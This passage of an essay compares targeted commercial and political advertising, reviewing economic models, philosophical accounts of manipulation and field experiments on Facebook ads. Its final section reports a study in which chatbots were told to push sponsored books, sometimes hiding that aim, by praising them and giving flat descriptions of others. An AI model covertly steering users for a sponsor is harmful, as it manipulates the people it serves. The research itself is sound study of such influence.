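If shoppers do learn from experience, the 50 buyers should stop buying the cure after a month or two, and the $240,000 is far too high. But that depends on whether they can tell it doesn't work. A cold goes away by itself, so someone who takes echinacea may reasonably think it helped. Using some other products makes people less likely to stop. In the late nineteenth century, Americans spent $60 million a year on patent medicines, some of which contained morphine or cocaine. Glaeser and Ujhelyi describe one, Peruna, whose only active ingredient seems to have been alcohol, which probably did make buyers feel better for an hour. The head of the trade's association said in 1900 that the trade spent between a third and a half of its revenue on advertising.

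Continuous exposure is therefore most dangerous when the harm appears late, when people would have recovered without the product, or when the product is addictive. For bicycles and most groceries, repeated buying protects people better than any campaign deadline could. Political exposure also continues to some extent between elections, since parties and pressure groups can run ads about issues or ask for donations at any time.

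### Who responds to the ad

Glaeser and Ujhelyi's model shows how companies can gain by misleading people. Suppose two firms sell a product that harms health and costs nothing to make. Its value to 1,000 potential buyers, after subtracting the harm to their health, is spread evenly between minus $40 and $60. If everyone knows the product's true value to them, the model predicts a price of $20 and 400 buyers. If ads make everyone underestimate the health costs by $30, the price rises to $30 and 600 people buy, half of whom pay more than the product is worth to them. The buyers' combined gain falls from $8,000 to zero, while the firms' profits, before the cost of the ads, rise from $8,000 to $18,000.

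Profits rise by $2,000 more than buyers lose. Glaeser and Ujhelyi conclude that some misinformation can benefit society as a whole. Firms with few competitors charge high prices and sell too little, and misled buyers offset this by buying more. This conclusion counts a dollar of profit as equal to a dollar lost by a customer, and it assumes that the product harms everyone equally. They acknowledge that if it harms some people more than others, misinformation can add to the damage by persuading the wrong people to buy. In the first version of the paper, Glaeser and Ujhelyi (2006) thought that the benefit was probably an "intellectual curiosity" for products as harmful as cigarettes.

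Glaeser and Ujhelyi then let the firms divide buyers into two groups, one that values the product more than the other, and aim ads at either. Firms put all their misleading ads into whichever group contains the people on the verge of buying, because lying to someone who would buy anyway, or who never will, earns nothing. A ban that covers only the other group therefore achieves nothing. Both groups are equally easy to mislead, so firms are targeting the most responsive people, not the most gullible or the most easily harmed. Glaeser and Ujhelyi suggest that companies may aim at the young because they are new customers, and that banning such ads may make sense even if young people think as clearly as adults.

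In this model, then, precise targeting picks out the people most easily harmed only when they are also the people most likely to respond. The person most likely to respond to a bicycle ad wants a bicycle and benefits from seeing the ad. With gambling, the two groups overlap. Suppose a casino bids $40 for each new deposit. If the platform estimates a one-in-1,000 chance that an occasional gambler will make one, showing that person the ad is worth 4 cents. If someone who gambles most nights has a one-in-50 chance, it is worth 80 cents. The delivery algorithm will favour the second person, although nobody at the casino or the platform has decided to look for addicts. A casino that uploads a list of its highest-spending customers and asks for a lookalike audience gets a similar result.

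Campaigns also look for people who respond, but a voter has only one vote to give, however frightened or lonely they appear in the data. A casino can take someone's savings and then give them a reason to come back. Fundraising, the aim of much political advertising, is the exception. A campaign can ask the same donor for money repeatedly, so it has the same incentive as a casino to keep targeting the people who find it hardest to say no.

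## The case that the advertiser is not what matters

A campaign that keeps asking a lonely donor for money and a casino that keeps inviting the same gambler back can use the same platform, the same kind of list and much the same appeal. Some writers conclude that it is a mistake to compare the two buyers, though they disagree about what to look at instead. Several philosophers think the technique wrongs its target, whoever pays for it. Others object to the system of data and prediction that both buyers pay to use. The economist Ronald Coase thought that governments should apply the same test to the sale of goods and the spread of opinions.

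### The same trick on a shopper and a voter

Susser and colleagues define manipulation by what it does to a person's decision, so it makes no difference what the manipulator is selling. In a longer paper, *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) apply their account to ads aimed at vulnerable teenagers, apps that steer gig workers, and the psychological profiling of voters.

In the teenage case, an Australian newspaper reporting on internal Facebook documents in 2017 said the company could tell when young users felt "defeated" or "useless". Facebook replied that it had never used this information to target ads, but it did not deny that it could. The gig work case involves no advertiser. When Uber drivers tried to leave the app, it reminded them how close they were to an earnings goal, playing on people's reluctance to stop just short of a target.

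Susser and colleagues think that such influence damages people's autonomy by leading them towards ends they didn't choose or by making them act for reasons they wouldn't recognise as their own. An ad with a doctor's contact details on a health website manipulates nobody, because visitors are already looking for that kind of help. But if a psychiatrist pays to reach people identified as depressed from their data, and only at the hours when they feel worst, the ad is manipulative even if the treatment is excellent. A candidate who showed those people ads about national decline at the same hours would be manipulating them too.

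They treat the money a manipulated shopper loses as a secondary harm. They argue that a law deals only with the symptoms if it stops people overpaying but leaves their decisions open to interference.

The objection may be too broad to single out targeted advertising. Holmen (2023), in *Is it getting too personal?*, imagines a retailer whose bread maker sells badly. The retailer brings out a more expensive deluxe model and always shows it first, so that the ordinary one looks cheap. In one version it emails the ad to random addresses, and in the other only to people whose data suggest they want a bread maker. Both ads exploit the same bias in the same way. Holmen concludes that critics should object to both ads or to neither, unless they are content to rely on intuition.

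He accepts that targeted ads could be worse in one respect. If companies knew which biases each person was most prone to, and when, they could catch more people at a weak moment and so violate more people's autonomy. But he says nobody yet knows whether companies can do this well enough to matter. This concerns how many people the technique affects, which is a separate question from whether the technique is wrong.

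A second difficulty is that manipulation, as usually defined, requires someone who intends to manipulate. Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that nobody can identify such an intention in many cases where algorithms select the content and ads people see. For example, an algorithm may increasingly show a casino's ads to the heaviest gamblers, though nobody decided to look for addicts.

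### Using people without caring whether they agree

In a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, edited by Jongepier and Klenk (2022), Fleur Jongepier and Jan Willem Wieland focus on the attitude of whoever is doing the influencing. They mention a colleague who didn't mind whether personalised ads got her to buy shoes, but did mind the advertisers' indifference to her. They also want a criticism of microtargeting that doesn't depend on evidence that it works. If microtargeting turned out to change almost no votes or purchases, a critic who relied only on its effects would have to say that nobody had done anything wrong.

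Jongepier and Wieland start from Immanuel Kant's example of a person who borrows money and promises to repay it without intending to. The borrower treats the lender merely as a means. Following the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld, they say this happens whenever someone uses another person without making that use conditional, as a matter of principle, on the person's genuine consent.

On this account, whether someone is used as a mere means depends on the attitude of whoever is using them, and the person's own consent may not matter at all. The supporting example is an imagined firm called Oxbridge Analytica, which profiles people's moral principles in order to get a fascist elected. Frank, one of the people it profiles, thinks it over carefully and approves. The firm neither knows nor cares, and its chief executive would laugh if told. The firm has therefore used Frank as a mere means even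 though he consented.

Jongepier and Wieland list eleven ways of failing to care about someone's consent, from not noticing the person at all, to hiding the chance to refuse, to outright trickery. Getting a click on a cookie banner that nobody reads doesn't count as caring about consent. A party also fails if it shows each voter only the promise that this voter will like, because it is tricking people into giving it their votes, even if no single ad contains a lie.

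Their account also partly answers Graff's difficulty. They describe a party that offers an advertiser a bonus for every extra voter and never asks how he finds them. They say the party's ignorance is no excuse if it is indifferent to his methods. The same reasoning would apply to the casino, which set a system to look for depositors and didn't ask whom it was finding.

Jongepier and Wieland accuse both corporations and political actors of using people as a mere means, but they hold the two to slightly different standards. A company might care about consent only because getting it is useful. A party has to want the vote to be the citizen's own political choice, which means giving people an honest account of its priorities. Jongepier and Wieland say in a note that consent may matter less in commerce, but they insist that companies and political actors must both at least care about it.

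They also take seriously the reply that consent is irrelevant. Asking people whether they mind being manipulated doesn't make it acceptable to manipulate them, so perhaps the practice is simply wrong, whatever anyone's mindset. The two authors say they disagree about how to answer this.

### A system that anyone can rent

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) think that philosophers have paid too much attention to single acts. They cover all the ways companies use AI to analyse people's data and steer their behaviour, including search results, recommendations and news feeds as well as ads. They examine three common complaints, about privacy, exploitation and manipulation, and find each fairly weak as one person's complaint but much stronger as a complaint about the whole arrangement.

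On privacy, Benn and Lazar point out that a predictive model can learn from as little as a fifth of a population. Suppose a website has a million users, and 200,000 of them let it record what they read and listen to. The site can work out which habits tend to go with being gay, then guess which of the other 800,000 are gay from the little information they can't avoid revealing. Refusing to share data therefore hardly protects a person, and agreeing to share it means little. They think the more serious problem is that the system gives companies a permanent reason to record everything, which gives whoever can see the records, including governments, too much power over everyone else.

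The complaint that targeted advertising exploits people also doesn't depend on who the advertiser is. One person's data is almost worthless, so exchanging it for a free email account is hardly unfair. The problem is that a few companies alone decide what to do with everyone's combined data, which is worth a great deal of money.

Manipulation is the complaint that applies most directly to advertisers. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be hidden, but Benn and Lazar disagree, since many biases work on people who know about them. Benn and Lazar think manipulation is more serious when it is more likely to succeed and when it leads to a worse choice. By that measure, a single targeted ad is a minor matter for both shoppers and voters. It probably won't change what they do, buying a second-best shampoo does little harm, and one vote almost never decides an election.

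They assess influence on groups differently. They use the term "stochastic manipulation" for influence that has a small chance of working on any one person but reliably shifts a population. A shift of a fraction of a percentage point can settle an election. Their retail example is the Amazon Prime badge, which nudges each shopper slightly, perhaps to the shopper's benefit, but together the nudges help put Amazon's competitors out of business.

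Their low estimate of the stakes in shopping is more plausible for shampoo than for gambling. They mention ads for unsecured loans, but reply that advertising seems to sway people less when more is at stake. That may be true of most people, but a casino can profit from the few for whom it is false. The evidence for large effects on populations is also thin. Benn and Lazar write that automated influence has "surely" played a significant role in recent political upheaval, but they don't measure it, and they complain that the companies keep the relevant data to themselves.

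Benn and Lazar have another argument, which doesn't depend on the ads working. People tend to think advertising affects others more than themselves. If enough citizens believe their opponents are controlled by ads, they will see no point in arguing with them. Benn and Lazar compare this to living among robots that look exactly like people, where merely suspecting that some of your neighbours are robots would destroy trust.

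On this account, advertisers matter little because the power belongs to the companies that run the platforms, and parties and shops are just their customers. Benn and Lazar even suggest that the worst manipulators online are ordinary users who spread lies, and that platforms steer people to them because sensational material holds people's attention.

### One test for soap and opinions

Coase, writing about government regulation in 1974, saw no fundamental difference between the market for goods and the market for ideas. In both, he argued, producers have some reasons to be honest and some to be dishonest, and consumers know only part of what they need to. Regulators in both usually mean well but are often incompetent or influenced by special interests.

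He accepted that soap, housing, oil and books might each need different laws, because the same considerations carry different weight in each market. But he wanted governments to ask the same questions about spillovers, ignorance and fraud in every market, and he thought the answers gave a much stronger case for intervening in the market for ideas.

On spillovers, Coase asked his readers to imagine a system in which people who spread an idea received the value of all the good it did and paid compensation for all the harm. No one could run such a system, but makers of goods face at least a rough version of it. As the International Center for Law & Economics' *Polluting Words* points out, drivers stop buying a car that injures people, and its maker loses money. Coase also doubted that the public could judge economic policies better than it could judge food. As for fraud, he said that people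 welcome government action against false advertising but would dismiss out of hand a "Federal Political Commission" that did the same for politicians' speeches.

Coase blamed intellectuals for people's acceptance of the difference. They trade in ideas, he argued, and therefore think that everybody else's trade needs regulating. He also wrote that the British press defended its own freedom while supporting restrictions that for years kept the BBC from broadcasting any news before seven in the evening. None of this shows that the distinction is mistaken, since people can hold a sound view for selfish reasons. Coase was similarly suspicious of American courts and, according to Stone's *Ronald Coase's First Amendment* (2011), found no principled basis for their giving advertising less protection than other speech.

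Coase borrowed from Aaron Director, a Chicago economist who made a similar case in 1953 in a paper that a law journal reprinted as *The Parity of the Economic Market Place* (Director, 1964). Director argued that, for most people, the freedom to choose a job or a purchase matters as much as the freedom to take part in politics. But according to *Aaron Director on the Market for Goods and Ideas* (2004), an essay from FEE, an American free-market foundation, he drew much the same contrast as Lock and Harris between a vote, which binds the losers too, and a purchase. Director used it to argue for leaving more decisions to markets.

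### Five dollars or a government

The main objection to this argument is that two acts can be equally wrong without being equally dangerous. Suppose an ad falsely tells two million people that most of their friends have already made a certain choice, and it fools one in every 200 of them. If the choice is a $5 phone case they didn't want, 10,000 people lose $50,000 between them. If the same lie exploits the same weakness to win votes for a presidential candidate, and all 10,000 people would otherwise have voted for the rival, the margin moves by 20,000 votes, enough to change the government in a very close election.

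If the commercial ad sells a high-interest loan instead of a phone case, and the candidate is 15 points ahead, only the commercial ad does damage. The objection shows that the stakes matter, and that whether the buyer is a party or a company is only a rough guide to them.

Those who object to the technique can easily accept this, because their claim is that the technique is wrong. Susser and colleagues say that manipulation in politics threatens democracy as well as the individual, and that people tolerate more interference when they shop than when they vote. Jongepier and Wieland present their argument as adding to worries about consequences, and they chose political microtargeting as their main case partly because it threatens democracy. But if the wrong is the same everywhere, it doesn't help a regulator with a limited budget decide where to look first.

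The wrong may also differ somewhat between political and commercial advertising. A candidate risks the interests of millions of people who never believed the ad, unlike a seller of phone cases. The opening chapter of the same book, also called *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022), discusses "aggravating factors", which can make manipulation more effective, more harmful or harder to escape. These include personalisation and an organisation's moral compass, so the advertiser's character does affect the judgement.

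The remedies that these philosophers propose mostly apply to methods of targeting. Susser and colleagues want companies to collect less data and the public to be more sceptical of the benefits of personalisation. They also want people to understand who is trying to influence them, how and why, which a privacy notice alone won't achieve. But they say the response should depend on the area of life, which leaves room for stricter rules in elections. Jongepier and Wieland suggest that websites could give people a real chance to refuse, even if that makes the sites slower to use, or that governments could ban microtargeting. They don't consider a ban excessive, because they think parties are very unlikely to use the technique while caring about consent.

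Benn and Lazar can accept part of the objection. They already measure manipulation partly by how much worse it makes the outcome, and they call politics the most obvious setting for stochastic manipulation. But they would have reason to doubt that banning political ads would remove the danger, because shops would keep paying for the data and predictions, and the platforms could still use them to send voters their own message.

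They would prefer societies to decide collectively how companies may use behavioural data, but admit they don't know who should enforce the decision. Leaving enforcement to the platforms adds to a power that nobody holds to account. They think giving national governments the same access would be worse, because governments already have so much power over their citizens. So who controls the system matters much more to them than who buys the ads.

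Coase's approach has the least trouble with the objection, because he expected the same considerations to have different weights in different markets. A wrongly elected government is an enormous spillover, which counts under his test. On the need for intervention alone, his position is close to the view that political persuasion is more dangerous than commercial persuasion. He stopped short of recommending regulation because that depends on how well governments would do it. People tend to assume that governments are incompetent to regulate ideas but capable of regulating goods. If governments are that incompetent in both markets, they should regulate goods less, and if they are that capable in both, they should regulate ideas more. He also allowed for something in between, with less regulation of goods and perhaps more of ideas.

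There is reason to expect governments to regulate political ads worse than commercial ones. A government usually has nothing to gain from ruling that a bicycle shop's ad is misleading, but it may when the ad comes from a challenger who wants to replace it.

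## Whether targeted ads change votes or purchases more

The comparison between parties and companies depends partly on how well their ads work. Looking only at people who saw an ad doesn't show whether it changed what they did. A campaign that targets its own supporters will find that most of its audience voted for it, and a shop that advertises to people with a bicycle in their online basket will find that many of them bought one, but most of these people would have done so anyway. To measure the ads' effect, researchers have to withhold them from a randomly chosen group and compare that group with everyone else.

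### Six weeks without political ads

In a journal article published in March 2026, Allcott and colleagues reported an experiment they ran before the 2020 American presidential election with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. From 24 September to 3 November, Meta removed all political ads from the feeds of a randomly chosen group on each platform and showed other ads instead. On Facebook, another group lost only the list-targeted ads, which campaigns aim using their own data. Everyone else kept a normal feed. Participants knew that the researchers might alter what they saw, but not that the change concerned ads.

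The average Facebook user with a normal feed saw 23 political ads a week, and the top 1% saw at least 175. Removing only the list-targeted ads cut the average to 10 a week. It cut ads from groups with financial ties to the presidential race by a larger share, from nearly five a week to about one every two weeks.

Few of these ads reached people who might have changed their minds. Between 81% and 89% of the presidential ads that Democrats and Republicans saw favoured their own party, depending on how broadly the researchers defined a presidential ad. Independents saw the fewest political ads, and undecided voters saw fewer than decided voters. Requests for donations made up 46% of the presidential ads and went mainly to a party's own supporters. Persuasion was the most common aim only among ads that reached the other party's supporters.

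After the election, the researchers surveyed the participants and checked official records of who had voted and donated. They looked for changes in nine outcomes, including political knowledge, hostility towards the other party, belief that elections are fair, opinions of Trump, turnout and vote choice. They detected no changes on either platform, whether they removed all political ads or only the list-targeted ones. People who saw no political ads on Facebook seemed to engage slightly more with other political posts, but the difference could have been due to chance.

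The result on hostility matters because critics such as Mráz fear that targeted ads divide people even when they change no votes. The data rule out a change of more than 0.043 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ. By one estimate, hostility between American parties has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so the ads could have added at most about two years' growth. This is strong evidence against a dramatic effect, though two years' growth in six weeks would still be a lot if it happened at every election.

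One result did suggest that list-targeted ads affect votes. When Meta removed only those ads, the vote shifted towards Trump by 2.7 votes per 100 people. Allcott and colleagues think this was chance, because they made 27 comparisons of this kind and one or two would pass the usual statistical test even if the ads had no effect. Removing all political ads, most of which were list-targeted, produced no such shift. The shift also came mainly from people who would have seen few political ads, and their opinion of Trump didn't change.

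The paper's wording makes its turnout result look far more precise than it is. The paper rules out any effect above 0.0069 percentage points, or about seven voters in 100,000, but the experiment was designed to detect a change of 1.5 points. The figure is a proportion, so the correct limit is 0.69 percentage points, or about seven voters in 1,000. The paper's estimate of extra voters per dollar only makes sense if the turnout figures are proportions. Even the corrected limit covers only how much turnout could have risen when the ads were removed. Based on official voting records, seeing all the Facebook ads instead of none could have changed turnout by anything from a 3.2-point drop to a 1.3-point rise.

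The study has other limits, most of which Allcott and colleagues acknowledge. Meta invited 14.6 million Facebook users, and about one in 200 completed the opening survey. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble the platform's users, but people who agree to join a study may respond to ads differently from people who don't. The researchers also relied on participants' own reports of how they had voted. Meta paid the research costs and employed several of the researchers, but the academics had final control over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

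The most important limit is the setting. By late September 2020, most Americans had firm opinions of both candidates, and news about the race was everywhere. Ads may have more effect earlier in a campaign, or in elections that people know less about. Allcott and colleagues compare their results with an experiment on Mexico's 2018 municipal elections, in which Facebook ads described how the current local government had performed. Those ads gained an estimated 23 votes per 1,000 showings, compared with less than one in the American presidential race. The Mexican estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero, but ads may still help a little-known candidate for mayor more than they help a president.

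### What a vote might cost

Ads with no detectable effect can still be worth buying if they are cheap enough, so Allcott and colleagues estimated the return on Facebook ads in net votes. Net votes are the change in a candidate's lead, so a voter who switches from the rival counts twice.

The estimate relies on the fact that people mostly saw their own party's ads. Over the six weeks, the average Democrat or Republican saw 55 more presidential ads for their own side than for the other. At $25.10 per 1,000 showings, those 55 ads cost $1.39. Seeing the ads instead of none gained the person's own party an estimated 2.0 net votes per 100 people, though the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 4.2. That is about 14 net votes per $1,000, or 30 at the top of the range.

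At 30 net votes per $1,000, each vote costs about $33, so a candidate trailing by 10,000 votes could close the gap for about $333,000. The true effect may be zero, in which case no budget would be large enough. The estimated cost also depends on which ads are counted. The 30-vote figure includes spending on any ad whose text concerned the presidential race. Counting only ads from groups with known financial ties to the campaigns gives a lower cost per vote, because the same votes are attributed to less spending.

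| Estimate | Net votes per $1,000 | Cost of 10,000 net votes |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, broad definition, best estimate | 14 | about $714,000 |
| Facebook, broad definition, upper limit | 30 | about $333,000 |
| Facebook, narrow definition, best estimate | 37 | about $270,000 |
| Facebook, narrow definition, upper limit | 77 | about $130,000 |
| Facebook, either definition, lower limit | below zero | no budget is enough |
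| Television, from earlier research | 6 | about $1.7 million |

Campaigns would find it hard to win votes at these prices. To gain 10,000 net votes for $333,000, a campaign would have to show its usual six weeks of ads to about 240,000 supporters who would otherwise have seen none. In a closely fought state, most supporters already see many ads, and another one probably has less effect than the first few. The rival can also spend $333,000, and the two sets of ads may largely cancel out.

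Even so, a third of a million dollars is a small sum in a presidential race, so the experiment cannot rule out that Facebook ads could decide a very close race. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the researchers wrote that the ads had at most a minimal effect on political outcomes but might have been worthwhile for campaigns because they cost so little. The ads may also have been worthwhile for fundraising. They raised donations by no more than $2.50 a person, but the data are consistent with a return of up to $2,208 on each $1,000 spent.

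### An $8.9 million campaign

Critics often complain that experiments on political ads test too little advertising. One American pollster compared them to feeding somebody a single potato crisp and then checking the person's health. Withholding all campaigns' ads for six weeks partly answers this complaint, and an experiment on one very large campaign answers it differently.

In the eight months before the 2020 election, a left-leaning non-profit called Acronym spent $8.9 million on online ads meant to turn people against Trump and towards Joe Biden. It aimed them at voters in five closely contested states whom its models rated as persuadable, with middling support for Trump and little interest in politics or a low likelihood of having a degree. It also randomly assigned some of these voters to a control group that would not be shown the ads. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*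 (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared turnout among 1,999,282 of the voters, including 287,735 in the control group. Facebook found about 60% of the people Acronym wanted to reach, and they saw an average of 754 ads each.

Turnout was 54.6% in both groups. After adjusting for differences between them, the researchers estimated that the ads lowered turnout by 0.06 percentage points, too small to tell apart from zero. The ads raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. That gap was only just statistically significant, and was wider in early voting than on election day.

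If these estimates are right and everybody votes the way they lean, then among 100,000 Biden leaners and 100,000 Trump leaners, the ads would bring out 400 more Biden voters and keep 300 Trump voters at home, a net gain of 700 votes for Biden. Acronym spent about $2.68 on each person it targeted, so the ads would cost about $536,000, or $765 per net vote. This leaves out anyone the ads persuaded to switch candidates, because the researchers could not observe switching. Their one firm conclusion about 2016 was that the $150,000 Russia spent on Facebook ads could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to affect the result.

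Aggarwal and colleagues had to leave out voters over 55 because Acronym hadn't kept a reliable list of the older people it targeted. This gap matters because older people vote more. But the study's main result fits earlier research. A review of 49 field experiments found that contact from campaigns had an average effect of about zero on how people voted in general elections. Contact did persuade people when it came long before election day and the effect was measured immediately, but the effect then faded.

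### Writing different ads for different voters

None of this shows whether campaigns would do better by choosing more carefully who sees which message. In 2022, Ben Tappin, David Rand and three colleagues tested this with video ads about an immigration bill and a universal basic income. According to MIT News' *Study*, an account from Rand's university, more than 23,000 people first watched one of many ads or none, so that the researchers could learn which ads worked on whom. About 5,000 others then saw either the ad that had done best overall, a random ad, an ad that a computer model had chosen to suit them, or no ad.

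Choosing the ad by a single trait, such as party, could make it 70% more persuasive than the best single ad. If the best ad won over 10 people in 1,000, the chosen ads would win over 17. Using up to four traits worked no better than using one. Sending different ads to Democrats and Republicans therefore clearly helped, but the detailed profiles that made Cambridge Analytica notorious added no benefit. The benefit differed a lot between the two policies and shrank in a second experiment modelled on a less common kind of campaign. The researchers also measured opinions about a policy straight after the video, and these are easier to change than a vote for president weeks later.

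Campaigns already run tests like this themselves. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. A campaign can learn from such tests which ads do well in a survey before spending money on them, but not which ones produced votes.

Picking the wrong message can also harm the campaign. Researchers writing on the LSE Impact Blog (2025) matched messages about climate policy very finely to individuals. Messages people were likely to dislike lowered support more than messages they were likely to like raised it. The fine matching beat a single broad message only among people who already favoured climate action. Campaigns therefore have a reason to stick to their own supporters, and opponents could use targeting to put people off a policy.

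The evidence for matching ads to personality is more favourable, but the studies measured something further from voting. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes four studies in which researchers used AI to fit political ads to people's personalities. In a simulation based on the results, a well-matched ad persuaded 2,490 more people in every 100,000 than a typical mismatched one. People counted as persuaded if they rated the ad above the middle of a five-point scale of persuasiveness, which they could do without changing how they vote.

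Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) then tested pop-up warnings in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. The matched ads kept their advantage even when people were warned. This is some evidence against the view of Susser and colleagues that people who notice an attempt to influence them can correct for it, and it fits Benn and Lazar's point that many biases affect even people who know about them.

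### Personality and purchases

Rand told MIT News that targeting is much harder to improve in politics than in commerce because Facebook learns about sales but not about votes. This difference doesn't show how many extra sales commercial targeting causes.

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reported three field experiments with ads that reached more than 3.5 million people. Some ads were matched to the audience's extraversion, and others to its openness to new experiences. The matched ads brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ads. Unlike most of the political studies, these experiments recorded what people did in everyday life.

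Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, replied that the designs could not show that the matching caused the difference. They worried mainly that Facebook's delivery algorithm might have shown the matched and mismatched ads to different kinds of people.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two ads are equally good, and each leads to a purchase by four in every 10,000 keen shoppers who see it and one in every 10,000 other people. If the algorithm happens to show the first ad to an audience that is 80% keen shoppers, it will make 3.4 sales per 10,000 people. If the second ad's audience is 40% keen shoppers, it will make 2.2. The first ad looks 55% better, although swapping the two would not have changed what anyone bought.

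Matz and colleagues accepted in *Reply to Eckles et al* that the algorithm can distort field studies in general, but argued that it was unlikely to explain their pattern of results. They have a point, because an algorithm that simply preferred one ad would not favour whichever ad matched the audience. But an algorithm that seeks out the people most likely to respond might find more of them when the ad suits the audience, which would exaggerate the benefit of matching. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that the same problem misleads advertisers who use platforms' own testing tools, such as the Meta tests that Burtch and colleagues examined. Allcott and colleagues avoided it by comparing everybody in one randomly chosen group with everybody in another, regardless of which ads they saw.

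The 50% figure is therefore best treated as an upper limit on what personality matching achieved in those campaigns. It also comes from comparing two ads, so it doesn't show how many people would have bought the product without any advertising, which the political experiments did measure for votes.

### Comparing clicks, sales and votes

Whether political or commercial ads look more effective depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a relative increase. Suppose one in 10,000 people who see a shop's ad buys something, and a better-matched ad raises that by 50%. That adds one buyer for every 20,000 people, or 0.005 percentage points. Acronym's ads raised turnout among Biden leaners by 0.4 points, which is 80 times as much. But since more than half of the people in that experiment voted anyway, 0.4 points increases the number of voters by less than 1%, compared with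 50% for buyers.

The amount of advertising also differed. Acronym showed people hundreds of ads over eight months, while a shop may show someone two or three in a week. A fair comparison would need the same number of ads, at the same cost, aimed at people equally likely to change their behaviour. That last condition is nearly impossible to meet, because most voters in a presidential election have held a party loyalty for years, while most people looking at bicycles online have not yet decided which one to buy.

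Clicks are the easiest result to collect but the least useful, because people may click out of curiosity or annoyance, or by accident. Acronym's promoted news stories drew clicks about 1% of the times they were shown, a rate that would satisfy many advertisers, but overall turnout did not change.

A sale is better evidence because money changes hands, but the platform often takes credit for sales that would have happened anyway. The bicycle shop that pays $40 for each sale Meta reports gets 25 reported sales for $1,000. If only 17% of them were due to the ads, as in the test that PPC Land described, the shop gained about four. Comparing those four sales with the 30 net votes that $1,000 might buy on Facebook would still be misleading, because the four come from applying one test to an imaginary shop, while 30 is the highest number consistent with the data and the real number may be zero.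 Buying a bicycle also means spending hundreds of dollars, while voting for a candidate takes only a trip to the polling station.

Votes are the hardest of the three to measure and the easiest to misreport, because people cast them once, in secret, and researchers usually have to rely on what people say afterwards.

The political experiments support a fairly confident conclusion that targeted ads on Facebook and Instagram have small effects at most in the last weeks of a presidential race, and that list targeting does not make them powerful. The ads could still matter if the race is almost tied. These findings may not apply to a primary, a referendum or a local election, where voters know less and a modest budget could pay for most of the ads they see.

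The evidence on how much a typical ad changes behavior is weaker for commercial ads than for political ones, but companies are probably better at finding people who will respond because they get better feedback. An average effect would not settle which use is more dangerous, because an experiment that measures only the number of new customers at a casino would count a recovering gambling addict the same as a tourist with $20 to spend.

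## Chatbots that sell and chatbots that campaign

Shops seldom withhold their ads from randomly chosen customers, so outsiders rarely learn what people would have bought without them. To avoid this problem, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, built an online bookshop where chatbots served most of the customers. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to write fluent replies. Unlike an ordinary ad, it can ask people what they want and change its pitch when they object. Other researchers have had chatbots argue about policies and presidential candidates, so we now have evidence of how much the same technology affects both shoppers and voters.

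### A bookshop with sponsored books

Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks and asked each to choose a free one from a catalogue of 5,495. They randomly selected a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse than the others. A person who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For one group, the chatbot listed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. For the other three groups, the researchers told it to talk people into the sponsored books and varied how open it was about this. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, towards which books.

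| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuaded | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuaded and hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no clear difference unless the chatbot promoted sponsored books. When it did, it redirected about half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book.

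The chatbots rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books, linked them to what the customer had said they liked, and gave the other books flat descriptions or added warnings. Customers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot played down the others. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own tactics. But it suggests a kind of influence that fact-checking would miss, since a lukewarm description of a book the customer would have loved contains no false statement.

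Only 22% of the people whom the chatbot openly pushed toward sponsored books noticed any bias. Most of those who did could name the right books, so the hard part was becoming suspicious at all. Labels and an advance warning helped people identify the sponsored books, but the rate of sponsored choices fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, which could be due to chance. Given the paper's margins of error, the labels might have cut that rate by as much as 12 points or not at all. The comparison is also imperfect because the people who saw the labels took part about three weeks after those who did not. The experiment therefore shows that labels are not enough, though they may still help. Carrella and colleagues got a similar result with pop-up warnings.

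After choosing, each person could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues read this as a sign that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, since people pushed into a choice they didn't want should have been more likely to give it up. But the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, and around two-thirds of people in every group took the dollar, so most of them evidently didn't care much about the book they had picked.

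When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion and by about one in the search group. A few people minded, but the persuasion, though strong, did hardly any harm, because the worst possible outcome was a free book that the reader liked slightly less than another.

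### Arguing about policies and candidates

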